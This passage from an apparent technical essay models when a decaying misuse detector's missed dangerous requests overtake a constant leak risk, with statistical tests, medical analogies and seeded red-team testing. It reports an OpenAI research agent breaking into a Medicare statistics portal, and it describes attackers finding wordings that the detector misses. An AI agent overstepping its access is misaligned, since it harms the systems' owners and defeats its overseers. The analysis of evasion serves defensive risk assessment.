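So far the number of conversations has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that use grows by 10% a month and raises both hazards by the same factor, since more conversations bring more chances of a leak and more dangerous requests. The hazard crossover stays at 3.1 months, because a shared factor doesn't change when the two hazards are equal. The cumulative crossover moves from 6.1 months to 5.6 on the linear curve, and from 9.8 to 9.1 on the exponential one.

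Growth in use moves T* earlier because it gives more weight to later months, when missed requests are the greater danger. This holds for any pattern of growth, as can be shown by measuring use relative to its level at t_h. Use is below that level before t_h, so the constant source builds a smaller lead than it would if use were fixed at that level. After t_h, use is above that level, so the rising source closes the gap faster. Both effects make the crossover earlier, but it can never come before t_h, because the rising source does not start to gain until then. Even if use doubled every month, the linear T* would be 4.3 months.

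Shrinking use delays the crossing. If use fell by 10% a month, the linear T* would be 7.0 months. If it fell by more than about 28% a month, the cumulative hazards would never cross, because by the time missed requests became the greater danger, too few conversations would remain for their cumulative hazard to catch up. The existence condition doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that the leak's hazard stays at λ and that the hazard from missed requests never falls.

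If the leak could happen at any time through a fault in a stored database, its hazard might not depend on the number of conversations. Growth of 10% a month would then raise only the hazard from missed requests, and the two hazards would cross at 2.4 months instead of 3.1.

### A hazard that rises and then falls

If the rising hazard later falls, the constant source may again become the larger risk. Suppose the hazard from missed requests follows the linear curve for nine months, then drops to 0.005 a month and stays there because people who want dangerous help move to a rival product. The two hazard rates cross at 3.1 months and again at nine.

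The cumulative hazards also cross twice. The hazard for missed requests overtakes the leak's at 6.1 months and reaches 0.257 by month nine, compared with 0.18 for the leak. The gap of 0.077 then shrinks by 0.015 a month and closes after 5.1 months, so the leak becomes more likely again at 14.1 months. An assessor who checked only at six and fifteen months would find the leak more likely both times and miss the eight months in between when missed requests were more likely.

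The timing of the fall determines whether the cumulative hazards cross twice or not at all. If people had left after five months, the hazard rates would still have crossed twice, but the cumulative hazard from missed requests would never have exceeded that from the leak. At five months it was 0.084, compared with 0.1 for the leak, and the gap would only have grown after that.

Whether the cumulative hazards cross depends on the average hazard. *On some properties of distributions possessing a bathtub shaped failure rate average* describes a class of lifetimes in which this average rises up to some age and then falls. The cumulative hazards cross twice if the average peaks above λ and eventually drops below it, and they never cross if the peak is below λ. When people leave after nine months, the average peaks at 0.0285, so the cumulative hazards cross twice if the leak hazard is 0.02. They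 don't cross if it is 0.03, even though the hazard from missed requests is above 0.03 for more than four months.

Assuming a single crossing can therefore make estimates less accurate. Henderson and colleagues ran a simulation in which they applied their method, which allows at most one crossing, to survival curves that cross twice. With 200 patients, the method's mean squared error for the difference in average survival time was about 55% larger than that of a standard method without this restriction. With 800 patients it was about 86% larger, because more data reduced the random error but not the error from the wrong assumption.

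The number of crossings is also a poor guide to how much the risks differ. Sauerberg compared 69,188 pairs of life tables and found that the survival curves crossed in 59.8% of them, but the reversal was usually very small. In the example with two crossovers, the rising source's largest lead comes at month nine, when there is a 23% chance that a missed request has happened and a 16% chance that a leak has.

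## How sensitive the crossover is to the assumptions

With the leak's hazard at 0.02 a month, the cumulative crossover T* came at 6.1 months on the linear curve and 9.8 on the exponential one. Both times depend on illustrative values for the leak hazard and the demand rate, and on a final miss rate based on about 21 missed prompts. An error in any of these moves T*, and moves it further if the two cumulative hazards cross at a shallow angle.

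### How an error in an input moves the date

Let D(T) = H(T) − λT be the rising source's cumulative hazard minus the constant source's, which is zero at T*. If some input θ changes by a small amount Δθ, D at the old date changes by (∂D/∂θ)Δθ. Around T*, D also grows by h(T*) − λ a month, so the date has to shift until this growth cancels the change:

ΔT* ≈ −(∂D/∂θ) · Δθ / (h(T*) − λ)

In the formula for the crossover date's sensitivity, the denominator is the rising hazard minus the constant hazard at the crossover. If this difference is small, the cumulative hazard curves are nearly parallel where they cross, so a small error in either one moves the date a long way. The same error hardly moves the date if the difference is large.

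For an error in the leak's hazard, ∂D/∂λ is −T*, which gives a simple rule in percentages:

percentage change in T* ≈ λ / (h(T*) − λ) × percentage change in λ

On the linear curve, the hazard of missed requests is 0.038 a month at T*, so the multiplier is 0.02/0.018, or 1.1. If the leak's hazard, λ, is 10% higher than assumed, the crossover comes 11%, or 0.7 months, later. On the exponential curve, the crossover comes later than on the linear one but is less sensitive to λ. The hazard of missed requests has reached 0.074 a month by T*, so the multiplier is 0.37 and the same error moves the crossover by less than 4%.

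Dividing H(T*) = λT* by μT* shows that T* is the time at which the detector's average miss probability so far equals λ/μ, which is 2% in the running example. Doubling the rate of dangerous attempts, μ, therefore has the same effect on T* as halving the leak's hazard, λ.

T* is inversely proportional to the speed of decay, whatever the shape of the curve, because a detector that goes through the same decline r times as fast reaches any given average miss probability in 1/r of the time. A detector that decayed half as fast as the one Piet and colleagues tested would have a T* of 12.2 months on the linear curve and 19.6 months on the exponential one. The hazard crossover scales in the same way.

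For a Weibull hazard, h(T*) equals kλ, so the multiplier is 1/(k − 1). This matches the exact formula, in which T* is proportional to λ raised to the power 1/(k − 1). Raising the leak hazard λ by 10% delays T* by 10% if k = 2 and by 21% if k = 1.5. If k = 1.1, the same increase multiplies T* by 2.6, because the Weibull hazard rises so slowly that it is only 10% above λ when the cumulative risks cross.

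Extra layers of defence make the crossover date less sensitive to errors in λ. With two independent layers, k is 3 and T* is 40 months, and a 10% error in λ moves T* by only about two months. But if a tenth of each layer's misses are wordings that defeat both layers, T* falls to 32 months. The rule for λ doesn't capture this effect because it assumes the form of the hazard is correct.

### Curve shape against input values

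The table shows how T* in the running example changes as we vary one input at a time. For the month-nine miss rate, the range from 3.5% to 8% is roughly the range of true rates compatible with 21 misses among 390 prompts, if each prompt counts as independent evidence. The other ranges are only for illustration.

| Input changed | T* on the linear curve, months | T* on the exponential curve, months |
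|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| Leak hazard 10% lower, 10% higher | 5.4, 6.8 | 9.4, 10.2 |
| Initial miss rate 0.1%, 0.4% (instead of 0.2%) | 6.3, 5.6 | 10.1, 9.1 |
| Month-nine miss rate 3.5%, 8% (instead of 5.5%) | 9.8, 4.2 | 11.4, 8.8 |
| Demand rate halved, doubled | 12.9, 2.7 | 12.3, 7.2 |

Replacing the linear curve with the exponential one delays the crossover by 3.7 months. A 10% error in the leak's hazard would shift it far less, and the sampling error in the last month's miss rate could shift it about as much. The true sampling error is probably larger, because the prompts reuse the same templates. The demand rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. A company whose estimate of the demand rate was off by a factor of two would gain little from choosing the right curve.

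Uncertainty about the leak's rate hardly changes the crossover date. If the rate is constant but unknown, with the gamma distribution used earlier, the linear T* falls only from 6.1 to about 5.8 months. The shift is small because averaging over the possible rates lowers the leak's cumulative hazard at 6.1 months by only 0.007. Under the sensitivity rule, dividing this by the margin of 0.018 gives an estimated shift of about 0.4 months.

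The assessor's two forecasts are equal at 5.8 months, but the true crossover could come much earlier or later, so quoting that figure alone would give a false impression of precision. Under the same distribution, there is about a 10% chance that the leak's rate is below 0.002 a month, in which case missed requests are the larger risk from the start. There is also a 5% chance that the rate is above 0.06 a month, which puts T* beyond 19 months.

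### Crossing dates in medical data

Medical researchers meet the same problem when they compare survival under two treatments. McAndrew and colleagues studied it for pairs of Weibull survival curves, each of the form exp(−(rt)^k) with its own rate r and shape k. Setting the two curves equal gives the crossing time:

t = (r₀^k₀ / r₁^k₁)^(1/(k₁ − k₀))

If the two shapes are close, the exponent 1/(k₁ − k₀) is large and magnifies any error in the other parameters. McAndrew and colleagues found that a 10% error in a single parameter could shift the crossing by as much as 100%. In their example, 10% of patients in each group have had the event after one year, and after two years the figures are 18% and 20%. The curves cross at 365 days, with shapes of about 0.91 and 1.08. In their formula, setting the control group's rate 10% too low moves the crossing to about 716 days, and setting the treatment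 group's shape 10% too low moves it to about 866 days.

Changing one parameter at a time probably exaggerates how sensitive the crossover is. Researchers fit the rate and the shape to the same data, so an error in one tends to offset an error in the other. If both fitted curves still had 10% of patients experiencing the event by one year, they would cross at 365 days whatever their parameters.

McAndrew and colleagues simulated trials with between 200 and 1,900 patients in each group. The true crossing was always at 365 days, and the two groups' rates or shapes differed by 25% or 50%. As the trials grew, the errors in the fitted parameters shrank at the same pace in every case, but the error in the crossing date remained larger where the two curves were more alike. Each result averages only ten simulations, and the method covers only Weibull curves. The running example is a favourable case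 because its two curves have clearly different shapes. A constant hazard has a Weibull shape of 1, and a linear hazard starting from zero has a shape of 2.

Repairs of abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's largest artery, are a real example. Surgeons can replace the weak section in an open operation or line it with a stent inserted through a blood vessel. The stent is safer at first, but its advantage fades. *Two Decades of Endovascular Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* (Schanzer and Messina, 2012) reviewed three randomised trials and a study of 22,830 matched pairs of patients. The survival curves met after one year in one trial, two years in the other two, and three years in the matched study.

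The differences in risk varied much less than these dates. In all four studies, the 30-day death rate was 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points higher after open surgery. In the three studies that had followed patients for four to six years, the final death rates were within about one percentage point of each other. *Long-term Outcomes Associated With Open vs Endovascular Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* reports that the trials still showed no difference in overall mortality after 14 to 15 years. Because the curves are so close together, a few more or fewer deaths can move the point where they meet by a year or more.

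The crossover date can also differ between groups of patients. Meuli, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Stratification and Treatment Selection in Patients With Asymptomatic Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms*, used Danish records of 6,891 repairs and found that the curves generally crossed after six to ten years. But for low-risk patients, 30-day mortality was only slightly higher with open surgery than with the stent (1.8% compared with 1.1%), and the curves simply diverged in favour of open surgery. In one of the higher-risk groups, the stent's early advantage lasted throughout the 12.5 years of follow-up, although Meuli and colleagues warn that few of these patients were followed beyond ten years. A single date for all patients would have misled doctors treating either group. An AI company could make the same mistake if it pooled customers with very different demand rates.

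### When the date may be "never"

The crossover is most sensitive to the assumptions when the rising hazard levels off just above the constant one. For example, a second, weaker detector on the saturating curve might miss 10% of dangerous requests when new (s = 0.9) and lose effect quickly (δ = 0.1 a month). The leak's hazard is still 0.02 a month, which gives a 70% chance of a leak within five years.

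| Demand rate μ, per month | T*, months | Margin h(T*) − λ, per month | Chance of a missed request within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 25 | 0.0077 | 78% |
| 0.025 | 44 | 0.0047 | 72% |
| 0.021 | 189 | 0.0010 | 66% |
| 0.02 | never | none | 64% |

Lowering the demand rate from 0.025 to 0.021, a reduction of 16%, delays the crossover by 12 years. Lowering it by another 5%, to 0.02, removes the crossover. The sensitivity rule fails here because it assumes a small change. It predicts that this second reduction would only push T* from 189 months to about 369.

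An average crossover date may therefore not exist. Suppose the assessor considers every demand rate between 0.015 and 0.035 equally plausible. For a quarter of that range, the cumulative hazards never cross, so the average over the whole range is undefined. The average over the remaining cases is infinite, because T* is about 0.18/(μ − 0.02) months when the demand rate μ is just above 0.02, and this grows too fast as μ approaches 0.02. A simulation would still produce a finite average, but its size would depend on how close the random draws came to 0.02.

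The crossover time has a median if "never" counts as later than every date, and in this example it is 44 months. The probability that the cumulative risks cross within the horizon L is more informative. Here it is 23% for two years and 57% for five, and there is a 25% chance that they never cross.

### Simulating the probability of crossing

With several uncertain inputs, a simulation can estimate this probability without solving for T*:

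1. Draw a curve shape, its parameters, λ and μ from distributions that express the assessor's uncertainty. Draw inputs together if they are likely to be wrong together.
2. Calculate H(L) and λL for each horizon of interest.
3. Count the draws in which H(L) is larger. If the average hazard never falls, this is the probability that the crossover has happened by L. If it can fall, compare the two at every month up to L, since the rising source may lead only for a while.
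4. Count separately the draws in which the hazard can never exceed λ.

With 10,000 draws, the random error in a probability near 50% is about one percentage point. The distributions chosen in the first step are a much larger source of error.

In the running example, T* depends on λ and μ only through their ratio, so the crossover has happened by L if the detector's average miss probability up to L exceeds λ/μ. Suppose the assessor puts a lognormal distribution on this ratio, with a median of 2% and a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the median. The last column gives the two curves equal weight.

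| Horizon, months | Probability of crossing, linear | Probability of crossing, exponential | Both curves equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 1% | 9% |
| 6 | 49% | 7% | 28% |
| 9 | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| 12 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

At six months, the choice of curve changes the probability sevenfold. At 12 months, the two curves' cumulative hazards nearly coincide, so the choice makes almost no difference and all the remaining uncertainty comes from λ/μ. An assessor with a six-month horizon should therefore try to learn the shape of the decay, while one with a 12-month horizon would learn more from better estimates of the leak's hazard and the demand rate.

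### Gan's agreement clock

Gan's economic model of a pause in AI development contains another date that depends on assumed inputs. In it, two rival countries agree to stop improving their most capable AI for 36 months, and one is six months behind the other. If the country behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, catching up would take 8.6 months if the secret work began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two.

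The other country has to discover a breach and respond within the catch-up time. As that time shrinks, deterring a breach requires more intensive monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's baseline inputs, cooperation requires a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months, so it holds until month 18.9.

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement needs a catch-up time of about 3.4 months, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. The model stops applying then because the pause would end before a secret effort could succeed, but the threshold is still met. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement needs 13.8 months, more than the 12 available at the start, so cooperation never holds.

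The last workable date is also sensitive to small delays, because around month 18 the catch-up time shrinks by only about a quarter of a month each month. If a country needs one month to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, the date moves about four months earlier, to month 14.8. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the date moves to month 10.9. Doubling the time AI is assumed to need otherwise to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts moves the date only to month 19.1.

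All of these dates are illustrative. Gan chose the monitoring costs and the values that each country places on survival and control, and states that no evidence guides those values. When Gan replaces the chosen catastrophe risks with the higher ones that the model simulates for a race, cooperation holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The threshold compares the time a country has with the time it needs, so it is not a crossover between two hazards. It is relevant here only because its date also depends on when a slowly changing curve reaches a limit, which may never happen.

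*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, avoids this difficulty by giving a break-even value instead of a date. It considers a regulator who promises both a cap on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and a limit on how long safety measures may delay AI development. In the example, safety research has to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 57 to meet the cap. At the assumed research productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured this productivity, but a regulator can at least ask whether it is likely to exceed the break-even value. Even if it does, the lab may not meet both the cap and the deadline, because it also needs computing power to develop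 the model.

The chat assistant also has a break-even rate of dangerous attempts, above which missed requests are the more likely event. Over 12 months, that rate is 0.54 a month on both the linear and exponential curves. Over six months, it is 1.0 a month on the linear curve and 2.7 on the exponential one. The company may find it easier to judge whether it receives more than about one dangerous attempt every two months than to predict the month in which the risks will cross.

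### Why an uncertain date may not matter

Uncertainty about the crossover date may matter little to a company choosing which risk to tackle first, because the two cumulative risks are almost equal at horizons close to T*. Over six months on the linear curve, for example, the chance of a leak is 11.3% and the chance of a missed request is 11.1%. If the two events are equally harmful and cost the same to prevent, a company that ranks them wrongly loses little.

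Under the sensitivity rule, an error Δθ in an input changes D(L), the difference in cumulative hazard at a fixed horizon, by (∂D/∂θ)Δθ. Dividing that change by the margin h(T*) − λ gives the shift in the crossover date T*. A narrow margin therefore increases the error in the date without affecting the error in the comparison of risks. With the weaker detector, lowering the demand rate from 0.025 to 0.02 changed T* from 44 months to never, but the five-year chance of a missed request fell only from 72% to 64%, from just above the 70% chance of a leak to below it.

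This reassurance applies only to horizons near the crossover and to errors that change the cumulative hazards only slightly. Over nine months, a missed request is six percentage points more likely than a leak on the linear curve and three points less likely on the exponential one. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on the harm at stake. The two dangers are also not equally urgent at T*, because on the linear curve the hazard of a missed request is then nearly twice that of a leak.

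### Reporting the difference at stated horizons

A report that states the difference in cumulative risk at several horizons avoids most of these problems. It remains defined if the risks never cross, and it gives the size of the difference as well as its direction. For the running example, it could look like this:

| Horizon, months | Chance of a leak | Chance of a missed request, linear | Chance of a missed request, exponential | Missed request minus leak, percentage points |
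|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.1% | −2.6 to −4.7 |
| 6 | 11.3% | 11.1% | 4.3% | −0.2 to −7.0 |
| 9 | 16.5% | 22.6% | 13.4% | −3.1 to +6.2 |
| 12 | 21.3% | 36.1% | 35.9% | +14.6 to +14.8 |

With these inputs, a leak is more likely than a missed request over three months and less likely over 12 months. Which is more likely depends on the choice of curve only at nine months. The ranges reflect only the choice of curve, so a full report would add the uncertainty in λ and μ.

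Fay, Mateja and Grieco (2026) recommend a similar comparison for clinical trials in *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint*. They discuss treatments that worsen survival at first but improve it by six months. A single hazard ratio for the whole trial is then hard to interpret, so they compare the proportions surviving at a chosen time, using a difference, a ratio, or a ratio of the logarithms of survival, which equals the ratio of cumulative hazards. At 12 months on the linear curve, the ratio of cumulative hazards for missed requests relative to leaks is 1.9.

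Meuli and colleagues instead compare the average time that patients survive within a fixed period. Over 15 years, low-risk patients lived on average ten months less with a stent than after open surgery, with a 95% interval from about two to 18 months. This measure also reflects how early the deaths occur. At the linear T*, a leak and a missed request are equally likely to have happened, but leaks tend to come earlier, so a deployment facing only leaks averages about three fewer days without an event than one facing only missed requests. Fay and colleagues point out that comparing average survival time may miss an advantage that exists at the chosen date, so the better measure depends on whether an earlier event is worse than a later one.

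An interval around the difference is useful even if it includes zero. *Investigating non-inferiority or equivalence in time-to-event data under non-proportional hazards* gives an example in which the difference in survival between two treatments after 80 days is 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to 16.3. We can't tell from these data which treatment is better at that point, but a difference of 30 points is implausible. If we apply the paper's method at many dates, each interval applies only to its own date, and the chance that all of them contain the true difference is lower than the chance that any one does.

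Standard formulas for such intervals can fail when samples are small. Fay and colleagues describe an experiment in which all 20 vaccinated catfish survived a parasite and all 20 unvaccinated ones died. The usual formula gives a difference in survival of 100 percentage points with no uncertainty. A company with 20 deployments and no leaks could get the same false certainty. In Fay and colleagues' simulations, only a method that combines exact intervals for the two groups was reliable in every case, though its intervals tended to be wider than necessary.

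The report should also include the current hazards, because equal cumulative risks can result from very different trends. Li and colleagues, who compared statistical tests for crossing survival curves, conclude that the survival curves alone are not enough. But current hazards are harder to estimate from events. In the lung cancer trial that Henderson and colleagues analysed, the hazard estimates varied so much from one interval to the next that they were hard to interpret without smoothing. For the detector, the company can avoid much of this noise by testing the miss rate directly instead of waiting for incidents.

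## Estimating the two hazards from incidents and tests

Over nine months, the expected number of leaks from one assistant is 0.18, and the expected number of missed requests, on the linear curve, is 0.26. The most likely record, with a probability of 65%, contains no incidents. A single incident would be weak evidence of which risk is larger, because if exactly one occurs, there is a 41% chance that it is a leak, even though missed requests are by then the larger cumulative risk.

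Pooling data from many assistants improves the comparison only slowly. The company would need about 250 incidents, from about 580 assistants, to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that missed requests outnumber leaks over nine months. No company would accept that many serious incidents to learn which kind is more common. These figures assume that every assistant stays in service after an incident and that the company discovers every incident.

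### What an empty record shows

A record without incidents still limits how high the hazard can plausibly be. The 95% upper bound is the constant hazard at which the chance of no event in T months, exp(−λT), is only 5%:

λ_upper = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

After nine months without a leak, the upper bound on the leak hazard is 0.33 a month, about 17 times the hazard we assumed. Nine months without a missed request give the same bound, so we cannot tell from a record with no incidents which hazard is larger.

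Lowering the bound to 0.02 takes 150 months of operation without a leak, which 17 assistants accumulate in nine months. But if the true hazard is 0.02, they have only a 5% chance of completing those months without a leak. The company could expect to pass such a test only if the true hazard were much lower than the bound. At a true hazard of 0.002, the chance of passing is 74%.

For a rising source, the bound applies to the average hazard over the months observed. A hazard that climbs in a straight line from near zero ends at about twice its average, so nine months without an incident are compatible with a hazard of up to 0.67 in the last month. The ages of the detectors also matter, because data from new assistants provide little evidence about the hazard in month nine. Fifty assistants that run for three months and 17 that run for nine both provide about 150 months of exposure, but the younger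 group would have 1.6 missed requests on average and the older group 4.4.

An assessor who already has some idea of the leak rate can combine it with the record. The usual method starts from a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, whose mean is α/β. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1)·exp(−βλ), and the probability of n events in T months is proportional to λⁿ·exp(−λT). Their product is another gamma distribution, with shape α + n and rate β + T, so

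updated mean = (α + n)/(β + T)

A single leak changes the estimated leak rate much more than nine months without one. The distribution used earlier for an unknown leak rate had α = 1 and β = 50 months, which gives a mean of 0.020 per month. Nine months without a leak lower the mean to 1/59, or 0.017. One leak in that time raises it to 2/59, or 0.034, with a 90% chance that the true rate is between 0.006 and 0.080.

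The estimate moves less if the assessor is more confident at the start. With α = 4 and β = 200, the initial mean is still 0.02, but one leak raises it only to 0.024. Two assessors who start with the same best guess could therefore disagree about whether the same incident matters.

### Testing for a rising rate

The Laplace trend test checks whether events come later than a constant rate would produce. For missed requests, it works as follows:

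1. Observe every assistant from launch to the same age T, and note the detector's age at each of the n missed requests.
2. Calculate the average of these ages, t̄. Under a constant rate, the events fall evenly over the period, so t̄ should be near T/2.
3. Divide the gap by its standard error: U = (t̄ − T/2) / (T/√(12n)).
4. Compare U with the normal distribution. Under a constant rate, U exceeds 1.645 only about 5% of the time.

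Twenty assistants would have about five missed requests in nine months. Suppose these occur at 2.5, 4.8, 6.2, 7.4 and 8.6 months. Their average is 5.9 months, as the linear curve predicts. The standard error is 1.16 months, so U is 1.2. A constant rate would produce a U at least that high 11% of the time, so the test does not detect the rise, even though the hazard has grown more than 27-fold.

The power-law process estimates how steep the rise is. It sets the expected number of events by age t to (t/η)^k, so the rate follows the Weibull formula, but events can recur. The best estimate of the shape is

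k = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

For the five missed requests, the sum is 2.52 and k is 1.98, close to the value of 2 for a hazard that rises in a straight line from zero. But the 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 4.1, so the data are also compatible with a falling rate. With 20 events and the same estimate, the interval would be 1.2 to 3.0.

The table gives the approximate number of events that the Laplace test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise over nine months.

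| Change in the hazard over nine months | Events needed | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.055, linear | 19 | 75 |
| 0.002 to 0.055, exponential | 8 | 55 |
| 0.02 to 0.04, linear | 165 | 610 |

The exponential rise takes fewer events to detect because most events fall in the last few months. A rise that only doubles the hazard is almost impossible to detect from serious incidents.

Reaching these numbers means pooling records from different assistants, which can hide a rising hazard. If the company launches assistants at different times, more of them reach month two than month nine, so events cluster at young ages. This can hide a rise unless the test allows for the time at risk at each age. Counting only each assistant's first event can also hide a rise, because the most exposed assistants drop out of the count early.

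Wolford and colleagues studied a reactor's backup water supply. They tested separately whether failure rates were increasing, whether they could pool the data, and whether the fitted model was adequate. They then calculated confidence intervals for the failure rates at each age and used them in a model of how often the reactor core would suffer damage, so the final risk estimate included the uncertainty about ageing.

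A pooling test has little power when events are scarce. Suppose ten of the 20 assistants serve schools, the other ten serve banks, and all five missed requests happen at the banks. If both groups had the same rate, all five would still fall in one group 6% of the time. That is the most uneven split possible, so the test cannot detect a difference at the 5% level with only five events, and passing it is no evidence that the groups are alike. The company should also consider whether the two groups attract the same kinds of attack.

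### Tests for hazards that cross

A company with hundreds of assistants might compare the times to the first leak with the times to the first missed request, using a standard two-group test. The log-rank test is a poor choice here because early and late differences can cancel out.

*A Maximum Weighted Logrank Test in Detecting Crossing Hazards* reports simulated trials in which one group's hazard began at half the other's and rose to 1.5 times it. With 240 participants followed for up to 42 weeks, the log-rank test detected the difference in only 27% of trials. It detected the difference in 75% of trials stopped after 120 events, but in only 55% of trials stopped after 200, because the later events offset the earlier ones.

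The paper's alternative adds a statistic whose weight changes sign. Early differences get a negative weight and late ones a positive weight, so differences that reverse direction add up instead of cancelling. The test calculates this statistic and three others, one that weights all periods equally, one that gives early periods more weight and one that gives late periods more. It then takes the largest and applies a stricter threshold to account for having tried four. In the 42-week trials, it detected the difference 81% of the time. MaxCombo, an established test that also takes the largest of several weighted statistics but has no weight that changes sign, detected it 53% of the time. When one hazard was always 1.5 times the other, the new test was slightly less sensitive than the log-rank test, detecting the difference 78% of the time compared with 84%.

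The new test works best if the analyst knows roughly when the hazards cross. By default, it places the change of sign where half the participants have had the event. In the running example, only about 6% of assistants have had a leak when the hazards cross, and even fewer have had a missed request, so the default would be badly wrong.

If the company knows the leak's hazard from long experience, it can compare the number of missed requests with the number expected at that rate. The one-sample log-rank test divides the observed minus the expected number of events by the square root of the expected number. Twenty assistants at the leak's rate would have 3.6 events in nine months. Five missed requests give (5 − 3.6)/√3.6, or 0.74, far below 1.645. At six months the expected test statistic is almost exactly zero, because the cumulative hazards are about to cross.

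*One-sample survival tests in the presence of non-proportional hazards* compares several replacements. A test of average survival time had almost no power when the hazards crossed, because the area between the curves before the crossing cancelled out the area after it. A test designed for crossing hazards did best. A combined test for early and late effects was a robust fallback with 50 or more patients.

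The crossing test would be a poor fit for the chat assistant, though, because it assumes that one cumulative hazard is a power of the other. If the constant hazard accumulates to λt, the other must accumulate to (λt)^k, and the two are equal at λt = 1 for any k. With a leak hazard of 0.02 per month, the cumulative hazards would therefore have to cross at 50 months, whereas under the linear curve they cross at six. The power-law process avoids this problem because η can vary.

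In the same paper, treating an uncertain reference rate as known substantially increased the number of false alarms, and the problem grew with the sample size. One correction multiplies the test statistic by 1/√(1 + π), where π is the size of the new group divided by that of the reference group. If the leak's rate was estimated from 40 assistants and the company now tests 20, the correction shrinks the statistic by 18%.

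### Testing the safeguard directly

The hazard from missed requests is μ · p(t), and the company can estimate μ and p(t) separately without waiting for harm. To estimate p(t), it can send known dangerous requests, called seeded attempts, to its own detector.

In a test with 200 seeded attempts, a detector should miss 0.4 on average when new and 11 when nine months old. If it actually missed 1 and then 11, a constant miss rate would produce an increase that large only about 0.3% of the time. Testing one detector twice therefore gives clearer evidence of decay than counting missed requests across 75 assistants, and it gives nobody dangerous help.

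The estimates are still rough, since eleven misses in 200 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3% to 10%. A new detector would probably miss none of 200. If it did, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on its miss rate, which is below the 2% at which the hazards cross.

A test halfway through helps to identify the shape of the decay, which strongly affected the six-month comparison. At 4.5 months, the linear curve predicts 5.7 misses in 200 attempts and the exponential curve predicts 2.1. Choosing the curve closer to the result would be wrong about one time in six. With 1,000 attempts, the predictions are 28 and 10, and this choice would rarely be wrong.

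Estimating μ requires counting the dangerous requests that arrive. Blocked requests are the best source, because a working detector stops most of the dangerous ones. But with 10,000 benign queries a month and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would also block ten benign queries a month, compared with about one real attack, so somebody has to read the blocked requests to identify the attacks.

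Nine months of sorting would yield about nine real attempts, giving a 95% interval for μ of 0.46 to 1.9 a month. Together with 11 misses in 200 seeded attempts, this puts the hazard at month nine between roughly 0.023 and 0.13, which is above the leak's hazard of 0.02 even at the lower end. A single assistant can therefore provide reasonable evidence that the hazards have crossed, even though it will probably have had no incidents.

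Blocked requests may fall because attackers have lost interest, or because they have found a wording that the detector doesn't recognise. In the second case, μ would appear to drop just as the danger grew.

The leak is harder to test this way because it happens only about twice in a million conversations. The company could run artificial conversations containing invented private data, but it would need 1.5 million of them without a leak to conclude that the hazard is below 0.02 a month.

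These estimates are valid only if the seeded attempts resemble future ones. If the company built its test set at launch and never changed it, the unchanged detector would give the same result every time. The tests would not show the decay, because it comes from new wordings. A set made from requests that the detector had blocked would be worse, since it would show no misses.

Repetition also makes a test set look larger than it is. If 200 prompts come from 20 templates, and the detector treats all prompts from one template alike, the company has effectively run only 20 tests. At a miss rate of 5.5%, it would expect about one template to get through, with a 32% chance that none would.

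Even a fresh test set can leave out kinds of attack that the detector usually misses. The retrained detector that Piet and colleagues tested missed roughly 90% of two kinds of attack that were not in its training data. If such attacks made up 5% of real attempts and the detector missed 5.5% of the rest, the overall miss rate would be about 10%, and a test set without them would understate the hazard by nearly half. The company could ask people who have not seen the training data to write some of the seeded attempts, but they may not anticipate new attacks.

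### Late discovery and better reporting

Incident records can also lag behind the incidents, and observing more assistants would not fix this. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) date the access to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs, and the company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September.

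The government announced the breach on 24 September, as Jose and Thomas reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026). The government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. The delay before the announcement was 97 days, and up to 54 of those passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident. OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product, so the case can't be used to estimate how often deployed assistants fail. It does show that a serious incident can take months to enter the public record.

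If every incident took three months to come to light, then at month nine the company would know only about incidents from the first six months. Its records would show an average of 0.12 leaks and 0.12 missed requests per assistant, and the two risks would look equal. The true figures are 0.18 and 0.26. The delay hides a third of the leaks but more than half of the missed requests, because most of the missed requests are recent.

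Varying delays in discovery can make a rising hazard appear to peak and fall. The table assumes that an undiscovered missed request has the same chance of being found each month, with an average delay of three months.

| Month of the event | True hazard (linear) | Share discovered by month nine | Rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 90% | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 81% | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.037 | 63% | 0.024 |
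| 8 | 0.049 | 28% | 0.014 |

A manager looking at the last column might conclude that the detector began to improve after month six. Detecting the rise with the Laplace test would now require more than 200 recorded events instead of 19.

Sorting events by the date of discovery creates the opposite error. With the same delays, the rate of newly discovered leaks would rise from 0.006 per month after one month to 0.019 per month after nine months, even though the true hazard of a leak is constant. The company therefore has to record both when each incident happened and when it was discovered.

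Knowing how long incidents usually take to discover makes it possible to correct the counts. In the table, dividing the rate for month eight by 28% recovers the true hazard. But the delays for recent incidents look too short, because the incidents that take longest to find are still missing from the data.

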